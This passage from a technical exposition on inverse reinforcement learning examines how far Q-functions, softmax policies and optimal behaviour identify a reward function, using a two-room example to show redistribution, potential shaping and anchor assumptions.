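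| Reward if the door sticks | Reward if the agent gets through | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| −10 | 9.8 | −0.1 |

Switching from one row to another is a next-state redistribution, a change to R(s,a,s') that leaves its average over next states unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that the optimal Q-function determines R(s,a,s') only up to next-state redistribution, and that the same holds for the soft Q-function and for the Q-function of a fixed policy. Two rewards have the same Q-function exactly when they have the same averages, because the Bellman equation has only one solution for given averages and the formula above recovers the averages from Q.

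An action with k possible next states leaves k − 1 rewards free. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. For example, if the door always works, the reward for trying to leave room 1 and failing could be a million. Random rewards add a similar ambiguity, since Q depends only on their mean.

Redistribution doesn't affect planning as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, because every policy keeps its expected return. It matters once they change. Suppose someone oils the door so that it sticks only one time in ten. A reward of −6.475 for sticking and 6.275 for getting through averages −0.1 with the old door and 5 with the oiled one. A reward of 6.025 for sticking and −6.225 for getting through also averages −0.1 with the old door, but −5 with the oiled one. Both rewards give the same Q-function for the old door, so that Q-function can't be used to determine which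 reward is correct.

Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for any state and action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments. We can redistribute the reward over next states to produce any average we choose in the new environment while keeping the average in the old one unchanged. The rewards must satisfy one equation for each average, and both equations can hold at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Knowing Q exactly in one environment therefore places no constraint on the average reward in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. Assuming that the reward has the form R(s,a) removes this ambiguity, but the Q-function alone does not.

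The second row of the table comes from a shortcut, R(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s'), which we can compute from a single observed transition without knowing P. Its average over next states is the correct expected reward under every transition kernel, so the target Q-function stays optimal however the environment changes. Few real preferences have this property. With these rewards, an agent in room 1 would keep trying the door even after someone nailed it shut, because each failed attempt earns 0.8 and an endless run of them has a discounted value of 0.8/0.1 = 8.

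Other data can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution changes the total rewards of individual episodes, although some potential shaping, which adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s') to the reward, does not. Such shaping does change the Q-values. It would leave the expected reward for every state and action unchanged only if Φ(s) = γ E[Φ(s')] for every action, and with finitely many states and γ < 1 only Φ = 0 satisfies that. Q-values and episode totals together therefore determine the reward of every transition the agent can reach.

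### Rewards built from features

With many states, modellers often write the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features,

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_d φ_d(s,a)

where a feature might be the distance a driver covers or the toll on a road. To test a target, we compute its reward with the inverse Bellman map and look for weights that reproduce it. This is a linear system with |S||A| equations and d unknowns. If the features are linearly independent, at most one set of weights works. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

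We can also run the test on the Q-values. Let π be the policy that takes the action with the highest target value in each state. The fixed-policy map is linear and invertible, so if a reward is a weighted sum of features, its Q-function under π is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals. For the two rooms with the reliable door, these totals are the discounted time the agent spends in each room.

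| Start and first action | Time in room 1 | Time in room 2 | Original target | Repaired target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | 1.9 | 8.1 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 1, move | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, move | 0.9 | 9.1 | 6 | 8.2 |

The repaired target equals time in room 2 minus time in room 1 in every row. For the original target, the third row requires a weight of 1 on room 2, and the second row then requires a weight of −1 on room 1. These weights give 6.2 in the first row, but the target there is 5.

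*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) uses the same property for state-only rewards on continuous spaces, where the weighted sum may have infinitely many terms.

Features have a different role when the reward is inferred from behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends them because many rewards fit an observed policy, and a smaller set of features makes it easier to identify a single reward. Some ambiguity may remain, as when Cao and colleagues restrict a linear-quadratic problem to quadratic rewards and a single agent's policy still leaves a family with three free coefficients. With a known Q-function, only one R(s,a) is possible, so features can't narrow the choice, though they may make the reward easier to interpret.

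### Rewards with a known bound

If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, no Q-value can exceed Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + …, so every target must satisfy |Q(s,a)| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ).

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, and the original two-room target satisfies it but requires rewards of −2.2 and −1.2. The condition limits the size of the Q-values but not the differences between them, and a large gap between two actions may need a large reward. Computing the rewards and checking each one gives an exact test, which shows that this target needs Rmax to be at least 2.2. A simpler condition, |Q(s,a)| ≤ Rmax/(1 + γ) everywhere, guarantees that the rewards are within the bound but is not necessary. For γ = 0.9 the two limits differ by a factor of 19, so checking only the size of the Q-values is often inconclusive.

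For an entropy-regularised agent, the necessary condition changes because the entropy bonus counts towards the Q-values. Their permitted range moves up by γλ log|A|/(1 − γ). With two actions, λ = 1 and the numbers above, the range is about −3.8 to 16.2 instead of −10 to 10.

Unlike the other restrictions, a bound doesn't reduce the number of free rewards. If a target's rewards are strictly within the bound, they stay within it after a small change to any target value. By contrast, almost any small change to a target that passes the state-only test makes it fail.

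A bound also limits the effect of next-state redistribution. If all rewards lie between −3 and 3, the average reward for trying the oiled door from room 1 must be between −2.42 and 2.22. This range is wide, but without the bound the average would have no limit.

### When no exact reward exists

If a target fails the test for a restricted class, we can still find the allowed reward closest to the one the inverse Bellman map returns. A least-squares fit minimises the sum of squared differences between the two, and can give some states and actions more weight. Kang notes that for a closed linear class this projection is unique and never increases the weighted distance between two functions. State-only rewards and rewards built from finitely many features are both closed linear classes.

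With equal weights, the best state-only fit is the reward averaged over actions. For the original two-room target, this gives R(1) = (−2.2 − 1)/2 = −1.6 and R(2) = (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1. Each fitted value is within 1.1 of the rewards it replaces, but the optimal Q-values become −3.85, −2.5, −1 and −2.35, against targets of 5, 8, 10 and 6.

The target Q-function is not optimal for the fitted reward, because changing even one entry of the reward given by the inverse Bellman map changes the optimal Q-function. The error in Q can be much larger than the error in the reward because errors accumulate over time. If no reward is off by more than ε and the largest resulting error in Q is D, the Bellman equation gives D ≤ ε + γD, so D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Here the bound is 1.1/0.1 = 11, and staying in room 2 reaches it because the agent loses 1.1 in every period.

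The best actions stayed the same in this case, but they can change. If we lower Q(2,move) from 6 to 2, leaving room 2 becomes even worse than before. The map now gives a reward of −5.2 for leaving, the average for room 2 falls to −2.1, and room 1 has the higher fitted reward. An agent with the fitted rewards therefore leaves room 2 at once and never returns.

Putting all the weight on the best action in each room avoids this, since it gives R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1, the rewards of the repaired target. But it fails if staying is the best action in room 1 only because moving has a large penalty. A state-only reward leaves out that penalty, so the agent moves.

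Another approach is to choose the allowed reward whose optimal Q-function is closest to the target. This minimizes the accumulated error directly, but the maximum in the Bellman equation makes the problem nonlinear and harder to solve.

| | Target | Equal-weight reward fit | Best-action reward fit | Fit to Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R(1) | none | −1.6 | −1 | −1.60 |
| R(2) | none | −0.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
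| Q(1,stay) | 5 | −3.85 | 6.2 | 4.81 |
| Q(1,move) | 8 | −2.5 | 8 | 7.12 |
| Q(2,stay) | 10 | −1 | 10 | 9.69 |
| Q(2,move) | 6 | −2.35 | 8.2 | 7.38 |

Fitting Q cuts the largest error from 11 to about 1.4, mostly by changing the reward in room 2 from −0.1 to 0.97.

When rewards are bounded, the equal-weight fit clips each reward to the allowed range. With Rmax = 1, the original rewards of −2.2 and −1.2 both become −1, and the optimal Q-values are 6.2, 8, 10 and 6.2. The best values stay at 8 and 10 because clipping changed only the rewards of suboptimal actions and did not raise them enough to make those actions optimal.

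Cao and colleagues suggest a different compromise for the case where only a softmax policy is known and no state-only reward explains it. They choose V so that the reward depends on the action as little as possible in the least-squares sense. That reward still produces the observed policy exactly, because every choice of V does. When the Q-function is known, V is already fixed and can't be chosen this way.

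## What observed behaviour reveals about the reward

An observer who sees only an agent's actions has no Q-function to start from. In the two-room example, the observer sees the agent leave room 1 and stay in room 2. This could mean that the agent likes being in room 2, or that it likes walking through the door in that direction and gets nothing from room 2 itself. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

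### Splitting the reward in two

The advantage A is Q − V, so substituting Q = V + A into the inverse Bellman map gives

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] + A(s,a)

The first two terms, which we call the value part, depend on the action only through its effect on the next state. The remaining term is the advantage. The identity also holds for an entropy-regularised agent if V is the soft value.

With the original targets, V is 8 in room 1 and 10 in room 2, and the reward splits as follows.

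| Room and action | Value part | Advantage | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | 0.8 | −3 | −2.2 |
| 1, move | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, move | 2.8 | −4 | −1.2 |

Behaviour only shows how the actions in a state compare with each other, so it is evidence about the advantage column alone. An observer who also knew V(1), V(2), γ and the transition kernel could compute the whole value column.

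### What a softmax policy leaves open

A softmax policy gives the advantages exactly. Its formula is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V is the soft value, and taking logarithms gives

A(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

Suppose the two-room agent has λ = 1 and the four target Q-values 5, 8, 10 and 6. It leaves room 1 on 95.3% of its visits and stays in room 2 on 98.2%. The observer can compute the advantages from these frequencies: −3.049 and −0.049 in room 1, and −0.018 and −4.018 in room 2. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that V could still be anything.

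Fix a transition kernel, a discount factor below 1, an entropy weight λ above 0 and a policy π that gives every action some probability. The theorem says that for every function v of the state, exactly one reward function gives the agent the soft value v and the soft-optimal policy π. That reward is

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s')] + λ log π(a|s)

We can prove this with the soft version of the inverse Bellman map. An agent with value v and policy π must have the Q-function v(s) + λ log π(a|s), and only one reward has that Q-function, so at most one reward can work. To show that one does, take v(s) + λ log π(a|s) as the target Q-function. Its soft value is

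λ log Σ over a of exp(v(s)/λ) π(a|s) = v(s) + λ log Σ over a of π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The softmax policy for this target is therefore exp(log π(a|s)), which is π. The soft inverse Bellman map turns the target into the reward in the theorem, and it guarantees that the target is soft-optimal for that reward.

The function v doesn't have to rank the rooms in the order that the agent's movements suggest. If v is 10 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, the formula gives rewards of about −2.05 for staying in room 1, 9.95 for moving to room 2, −0.02 for staying in room 2 and −13.02 for moving back. An agent with these rewards also leaves room 1 on 95.3% of its visits and hardly ever returns, but room 1 is more valuable because an agent there can still get the reward for moving to room 2.

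Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument for this result. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function has |S||A| numbers. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in a state add up to 1. This leaves |S| numbers free, one value per state. With 100 states and 10 actions, the observer learns 900 of the 1,000 numbers needed. The 100 unknown values affect every reward, because changing one state's value alters the reward for every action that starts there and every action that might lead there.

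Even with a fixed end date, if the reward may change from one period to the next, the observer can still choose a separate value for every state in every period, except at the end, where a known final reward fixes the value.

Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result earlier, in 2002, for economists' random-shock model of choice. Kang states the result for continuous states with finitely many actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results to general state and action spaces for problems with a fixed number of periods.

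### Potential shaping

Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, lead to the same softmax policy, with soft values V₁ and V₂. Their advantages are equal, so they cancel when we subtract one reward from the other:

R₂(s,a) − R₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')], where Φ = V₂ − V₁

Adding a term of this form to a reward is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Every potential is possible, because we can put v = V₁ + Φ into the theorem. So once the observer has found one reward that fits a softmax policy, the others are exactly its potential shapings. (Many papers, including those by Skalse and his co-authors, write Φ with the opposite sign.)

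A potential Φ subtracts γΦ(s') from the reward when the agent enters a state s' and adds Φ(s') one step later, when the agent acts in s'. Discounted by one step, the later addition is worth γΦ(s'), so the two changes cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only Φ(s₀) for the starting state remains, and the agent receives it whatever it does. Kang checks this with the Bellman equation, where every Q-value in a state s rises by Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same.

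Conversely, Skalse and Abate prove that a change to the reward must be a potential shaping if it shifts the total discounted reward of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount, including trajectories that the transition kernel makes impossible. Adding a constant to every reward is one example, with the same potential in every state.

Now take the original two-room reward and let Φ be 0 in room 1 and 2 in room 2.

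| Room and action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 5 |
| 1, move | −1 | −1.8 | −2.8 | 8 |
| 2, stay | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2, move | −1.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |

Both Q-values in room 2 have risen by 2, and those in room 1 are unchanged. The optimal policy is still to move to room 2 and stay there, and an entropy-regularised agent would also choose each action as often as before. However, moving out of room 1 carries a smaller penalty than staying there under the original reward, and a larger one under the shaped reward.

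### When the door locks

Suppose the door locks while the agent is in room 1. Both actions now leave it there, so its choice depends only on the immediate rewards. Under the original reward the agent keeps trying the door, since −1 is better than −2.2, but under the shaped reward it stops, since −2.2 is better than −2.8. An entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 would try the locked door about 77% of the time under the original reward and about 35% under the shaped one. Even with unlimited data from before the door locked, an observer could not have predicted which of these would happen.

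This is consistent with a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. They showed that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process without an entropy bonus, whatever the transition kernel, provided that the shaping term uses the agent's own discount factor. The results are compatible because their shaping term is Φ(s) − γΦ(s'), where s' is the state that the agent actually reaches. If the door is locked, trying it leads back to room 1, and the term is 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0. The reward for the attempt is then still −1, and the agent keeps trying.

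The shaped reward in the table has the form R(s,a), so the lock doesn't affect it. It penalizes the agent by 1.8 for trying to go to room 2, even when the agent doesn't get there. Replacing Φ(s') with its average under the old kernel is a next-state redistribution, which makes no difference until the kernel changes.

After a change of kernel, the averaged shaping term equals the correct one for the new kernel plus an error of

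γ (E_new[Φ(s')] − E_old[Φ(s')])

Even a small change in the transition probabilities can make this error large, because behaviour in the old environment puts no limit on the size of Φ. Let Φ be 0 in room 1 and 10,000 in room 2. The shaped rewards are then −2.2, −9,001, 1,001 and 9,998.8, in the order of the table, and the agent behaves as before as long as the door is reliable. Now let the door stick one time in a hundred, in both directions. Under the original reward, the best plan is still to move to room 2 and stay there. Under the shaped reward, the best plan is to stay in room 1 and to leave room 2. The average reward for trying to enter room 2 is now 90 too low, because the agent receives the 9,000 penalty even when the door sticks. The average reward for trying to leave is 90 too high, because the agent receives the extra 9,000 for leaving even when the door keeps it in room 2.

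Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for rewards that may depend on the next state. They define a distance between two rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in another, even if the two transition kernels differ only slightly and in a single state. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except where actions have no effect on the next state, because a deduction from the reward in one period and a fixed repayment in the next cancel out at only one discount factor.

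### The reward that copies the policy

Setting v = 0 in every state gives the simplest reward that fits a softmax policy,

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

The average reward in a state is then −λH, which exactly cancels the entropy bonus of λH. Every state therefore has the same value, and an agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead.

Like the workshop reward that assigned 1 to each of the owner's usual actions, this reward keeps the observed policy optimal under every transition kernel, because v = 0 always satisfies the soft Bellman equation. After the door is locked, the agent still tries it 95.3% of the time.

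Maximum likelihood copies an expert by picking the policy that makes the observed actions most probable. A common form of inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score, counting the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for problems with a fixed number of periods, the two procedures are equivalent if every candidate reward has the form λ log π, even on a finite set of demonstrations.

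Some algorithms based on maximum entropy implicitly make a similar choice. They assume that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this is like assuming a constant value function, and so an agent that considers only the immediate reward. Their theorem shows that every value function v fits the observed policy, so the assumption never conflicts with that policy, but the policy can't be used to check whether the assumption matches the agent's actual reward.

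### What a deterministic policy leaves open

A softmax policy at least fixes the size of each advantage. If the agent always takes a best action, the observer learns only the signs. The advantage is zero for every action that the agent takes, and zero or negative for every action that it avoids. Writing ζ(s,a) for the unknown shortfall of an avoided action, we get

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] − ζ(s,a)

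where ζ is never negative and is zero for the chosen actions. The feasible set consists of all rewards of this form, for every possible V and ζ.

The identity at the start of the section shows that any reward for which the observed policy is optimal has this form. Conversely, any V and any permitted ζ give a target Q = V − ζ. Its largest value in each state is V(s), and the chosen action attains it. The inverse Bellman map therefore returns the reward above, for which the observed policy is optimal. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the same set, extending 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues. It also allows for an observer who doesn't know the agent's discount factor, which makes the set larger.

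A deterministic policy leaves |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) shortfalls free. That is |S||A| numbers in total, as many as the reward has, so the policy constrains the reward only through inequalities. Suppose the observer of the two rooms learns that moving out of room 1 has a reward of −1 and that staying in room 2 has a reward of 1. Then V(1) = 8 and V(2) = 10. The reward for staying in room 1 can still be anything up to 0.8, and the reward for leaving room 2 anything up to 2.8, whereas a softmax policy would have fixed both.

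The feasible set also contains rewards that leave an agent indifferent between all policies, so they can't explain why it chose the observed one. The all-zero reward, given by V = 0 and ζ = 0, is one example. Setting ζ = 0, V(1) = 0 and V(2) = 2 gives the rewards 0, −1.8, 0.2 and 2, which look more informative but are only the shaping terms from the earlier table. Observing a softmax policy usually rules out such rewards, because an entropy-regularised agent with no preferences would choose its actions with equal probability.

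If the observer knows that each chosen action is the only best one, every shortfall for an avoided action must be above zero, which rules out the all-zero reward. But multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another feasible reward, so the reward's scale remains unknown. A softmax policy with a known λ fixes the scale.

### More freedom than shaping allows

Under hard optimality in a single environment, shaping accounts for only some of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Raising the reward for staying in room 1 from −2.2 to 0.7, with the other three rewards fixed, raises the advantage of staying there from −3 to −0.1. Moving is still the only best action, so the optimal policy does not change. No potential produces this change in reward. A potential adds 0.1Φ(1) to the reward for staying in room 1 and 0.1Φ(2) to the reward for staying in room 2. Changing only the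 first requires a nonzero Φ(1) and Φ(2) = 0, which would also change the reward for moving out of room 1.

Cao and colleagues point out that the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers reward changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged under all transition kernels, and doesn't list every reward that fits one policy under one kernel. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. In a fixed environment, a policy also stays optimal when the advantages of the actions it avoids change, as long as none becomes positive. These changes can affect behaviour once the environment changes. For example, if the door locks, an agent that gets 0.7 for staying and −1 for trying the door will stay.

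### Rewards that depend only on the state

When the reward depends only on the state, the feasible set takes the form in which Ng and Russell gave it in 2000. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the next-state probabilities of the chosen action, and let P_a be the corresponding matrix for an agent that always takes action a. Treat R and V as vectors with one entry per state. The value of the observed policy satisfies V = R + γP_π V, so

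V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

The reward R(s) is the same for all actions in s, so the chosen action is a best one exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected value. This means that (P_π − P_a)V has no negative entry for any action a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

Each row of each matrix gives an inequality that is linear in R, so Ng and Russell could use linear programming.

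For the two-room policy of moving to room 2 and staying there, V(2) = 10R(2) and V(1) = R(1) + 9R(2). The alternative in room 1 is to stay, and the alternative in room 2 is to leave. Both lead to room 1 instead of room 2, so both give the inequality V(2) ≥ V(1), which simplifies to

R(2) ≥ R(1)

The whole policy therefore shows only that a state-only reward is at least as high in room 2 as in room 1, and the difference could be zero or arbitrarily large.

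### Which evidence leaves the least ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues give a precise way to compare how ambiguous different kinds of evidence are about the reward. One kind is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same evidence of the first kind also produce the same evidence of the second. So if we can compute one kind of evidence from another, the computed kind is at least as ambiguous as the original.

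A softmax policy is a function of Q, so it can't be less ambiguous than Q. It is strictly more ambiguous, since shaping changes Q and leaves the policy alone. The step from softmax policies to optimal ones depends on how the agent randomises. Some models apply the softmax formula to the ordinary optimal Q-function, with no entropy bonus in the agent's future rewards. The most probable action is then a best one, and the advantages are

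A(s,a) = λ [log π(a|s) − max over b of log π(b|s)]

An entropy-regularised agent's most probable action may not be optimal in the ordinary sense, because the agent also values states where it can randomise with little loss of reward. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an action that leads to a state with two equally good actions gains about 0.62 from the entropy bonus there, so the agent can favour it over another action whose ordinary Q-value is 0.5 higher. The observer can still find the optimal policies by picking any reward that fits the softmax policy and solving the decision problem without the bonus. The rewards that fit differ only by shaping, so they all have the same optimal policies in that environment.

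Skalse and Abate prove that both kinds of softmax policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. They also analyse an optimal agent that uses all the best actions in each state, so that the observer knows the full set. Its behaviour leaves V free, along with the size of each avoided action's shortfall, which need only be positive.

The ranking of all policies by expected return reveals less about the reward than a softmax policy with known λ, but more than the optimal policies do. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The ranking therefore leaves the reward's scale undetermined, which a softmax policy with known λ would fix. An observer who sees a softmax policy but doesn't know λ faces the same ambiguity as one who sees only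 the ranking.

We can count what each kind of evidence leaves free for rewards of the form R(s,a).

| What the observer knows | Numbers left free | In the two rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal Q-function | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax policy, λ known | one per state | 2 |
| Softmax policy, λ unknown, or the ranking of all policies | one per state, plus one | 3 |
| All the optimal actions | one per state, plus one per suboptimal action | 4 |

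If the reward may depend on the next state, next-state redistribution adds to the ambiguity in every row.

The extra ambiguity matters only for some uses of the reward. All four kinds of evidence are enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but only the first three are enough to compare suboptimal policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. For example, an agent that starts in room 1 could follow either of two bad policies, staying there forever or moving back and forth forever. Under the original reward, staying is worth −22 and moving back and forth is worth about −10.9. If staying in room 1 gives a reward of 0.7 instead of −2.2, staying forever is worth 7, while moving back and forth is still worth about −10.9. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, worth 8, so an observer who knows only the optimal actions can't tell which of the two bad policies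 is worse. This matters when someone trains a program on the recovered reward and has to stop before the program is optimal.

The last row of the table assumes that the agent uses every best action. An agent that always picks the same action from several equally good ones provides weaker evidence, because the observer can't tell whether an avoided action is worse or just as good. Skalse and Abate show that the observer then can't always recover even the set of optimal policies. The all-zero reward again fits the behaviour, and a program that optimises it might do anything.

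When rewards depend on the next state, Q-values and episode totals each determine something about the reward that the other does not, so not all kinds of evidence can be ranked by how ambiguous they leave it.

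## Assumptions that single out one reward

A softmax policy with a known λ leaves one number per state undetermined, so one extra fact about each state is enough to determine the reward. Econometricians usually get this fact by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In the workshop, the repair is the obvious anchor because an observer can ask a mechanic what it costs. For a firm, *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) suggests inaction, such as not entering a market, which typically earns nothing.

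### Random shocks in place of an entropy bonus

In the econometricians' model, the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock that only the agent sees. The shocks are independent across actions and periods, add to the reward, and do not affect the next state.

Kang derives the softmax policy from this model when the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution. Take λ = 1. A Gumbel shock is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), so the total Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x with probability exp(−e^(Q(s,a)) e^(−x)). The shocks are independent, so we multiply these probabilities to get the chance that even the best total is below x:

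exp(−S e^(−x)), where S = Σ over a of exp(Q(s,a))

This is the same distribution moved up by log S, which is the soft value. The density for action a winning with a total of x is its own density at x times the probability that every other total is lower. That product is

e^(Q(s,a)) e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) = [e^(Q(s,a))/S] × S e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x))

The factor after the multiplication sign is the density of the best total, which integrates to 1. Action a therefore has the best total with probability exp(Q(s,a))/S, as in the softmax policy.

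The product also shows that the best total has the same average whichever action attains it. If we centre the shocks to have mean zero, this average is V(s), and the shock on a chosen action averages V(s) − Q(s,a) = −log π(a|s). In the soft two-room example, the agent stays in room 1 on 4.7% of its visits, and the shock to staying then averages 3.05. On the other visits it moves, and the shock to moving averages 0.05. Because the agent sees the shocks before it chooses, it gains −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) from them on average, which is the entropy of its policy and equals the entropy bonus.

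Centring the Gumbel shocks changes the Q-values but not the choices. Uncentred shocks have a mean of about 0.577, which at γ = 0.9 raises every Q-value by 5.19. Applying the soft inverse map to those Q-values without correcting for the mean would overestimate every reward by 0.52.

Whether the two models match depends on the distribution and independence of the shocks. Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions as restrictive and say they are made largely for computational convenience, since normally distributed shocks give no such formulas. The independence assumption rules out shocks that persist from week to week, such as those of a workshop owner who is short of cash all winter.

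### From the anchor to the reward

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor action identifies the reward in this model. Kang gives the proof in three steps. Here a₀ is the anchor, which may differ from state to state, and g(s) is its known reward.

First, as we saw earlier, the log-probabilities give the gap between each action's Q-value and the anchor's.

Second, we find V. The softmax formula says that Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + λ log π(a₀|s), and the soft Bellman equation says that Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γ E[V(s')|s,a₀]. Equating the two gives

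V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s')|s,a₀]

The equation is linear in its only unknown, V, and has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent with a single action. Its right-hand side is a γ-contraction, so exactly one V solves it.

Third, we compute Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) for every action and apply the soft inverse Bellman map, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')].

Take staying as the anchor in the two rooms, with λ = 1 and its true rewards of −2.244 and 0.984. The log-probabilities of staying are −3.049 and −0.018, so

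V(1) = −2.244 + 3.049 + 0.9 V(1)

V(2) = 0.984 + 0.018 + 0.9 V(2)

The solutions are about 8.05 and 10.02, which are the correct soft values. The third step then gives −1.02 and −1.24 as the rewards for moving, which are also correct.

The proof assumes that the agent takes the anchor action with positive probability in every state. If a deterministic agent never takes it, log π(a₀|s) is infinite and the second step fails.

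### When the assumed reward is wrong

Suppose the observer guesses that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms because it is a form of doing nothing. The same three steps now give very different rewards for moving. The last column shows the results if the observer instead assumes that moving has a reward of 0.

| | True reward | Assuming stay = 0 | Assuming move = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, stay | −2.24 | 0 | −1.12 |
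| 1, move | −1.02 | 30.27 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0.98 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 2, move | −1.24 | −31.27 | 0 |
| Chance of trying a locked door from room 1 | 77% | over 99.9% | 75% |

All three rewards produce the same policy while the door works. More data from the same environment would not reveal the mistake, because every choice of g gives some V, and therefore a reward that fits.

To see why one wrong guess does so much more damage than the other, let e(s) be the error in the anchor's reward. The resulting error in V satisfies

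ΔV(s) = e(s) + γ E[ΔV(s')|s,a₀]

Staying keeps the agent in the same room, so the error recurs in every period and grows tenfold. The guess about staying is 2.24 too high in room 1 and 0.98 too low in room 2, which makes V(1) 22.4 too high and V(2) 9.8 too low. The guess about moving is also wrong, but by similar amounts in the two rooms, 1.02 and 1.24. An error that is the same in every state only adds that constant to every reward, and this never changes what the agent does. A good anchor's reward therefore doesn't have to be zero, as long as the observer knows how it differs between states.

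The false rewards can even reverse a prediction. Suppose the door jams on the side of room 1, so that the agent can leave room 2 but can't return. Under the true reward, the agent practically never leaves room 2. Under the reward in the second column, it leaves immediately, even though it receives a reward of −31.27 for leaving, because it then receives about 30.27 each time it tries the jammed door in room 1.

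Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a reward recovered with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens in a new environment. These claims are compatible, but the second is a concern for anyone who wants to use the reward for prediction.

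Some predictions are correct even if the anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that certain counterfactuals are identifiable even when the reward is not. In one such case, a known amount is added to the reward. Rewards from different anchors differ only by potential shaping, and this remains true after the same amount is added to each, so they still produce the same policy. For example, a bonus of 1 for staying in room 1 raises the share of visits on which the agent stays from 4.7% to about 12.8%, whichever column of the table we use. An economist with a wrong anchor can therefore forecast the effect of a fixed subsidy, but may get the effect of a new road badly wrong.

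### If only the state matters

Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. This can remove the ambiguity because shaping with most potentials makes the reward depend on the action. A potential Φ turns one state-only reward into another only if E[Φ(s')|s,a] is the same for every action a in each state. If only constant functions satisfy this condition, a softmax policy determines the state-only reward up to an additive constant.

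Suppose the reward is −1 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, the door always works and λ = 1. The agent picks the action that leads to room 2 on 85.8% of its visits to either room. The log-odds of that action are 1.8 and must equal 0.9 × [V(2) − V(1)], so V(2) is 2 higher than V(1). If we compute the reward in each room from the same action, R(2) is also 2 higher than R(1). An ordinary optimal policy would have shown only that R(2) is at least R(1).

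Unlike an anchor, the assumption that reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data. In the original soft example, the log-odds of going to room 2 are 3 from room 1 and 4 from room 2. A state-only reward would need V(2) − V(1) to be both 3.33 and 4.44, so no such reward fits. The restriction that makes the assumption testable also excludes many plausible agents, such as drivers whose toll depends on which road they take from a junction.

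### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine built a state-only reward into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the expert. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's transitions from the imitator's. As Kang sets it out, the discriminator gives each transition a score

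f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

and estimates the probability that the expert produced it as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the imitator's current policy. The imitator receives f − log π(a|s) for each transition, so it maximises the score plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. Here g is a candidate reward, not an anchor's known reward, and h is a candidate value function.

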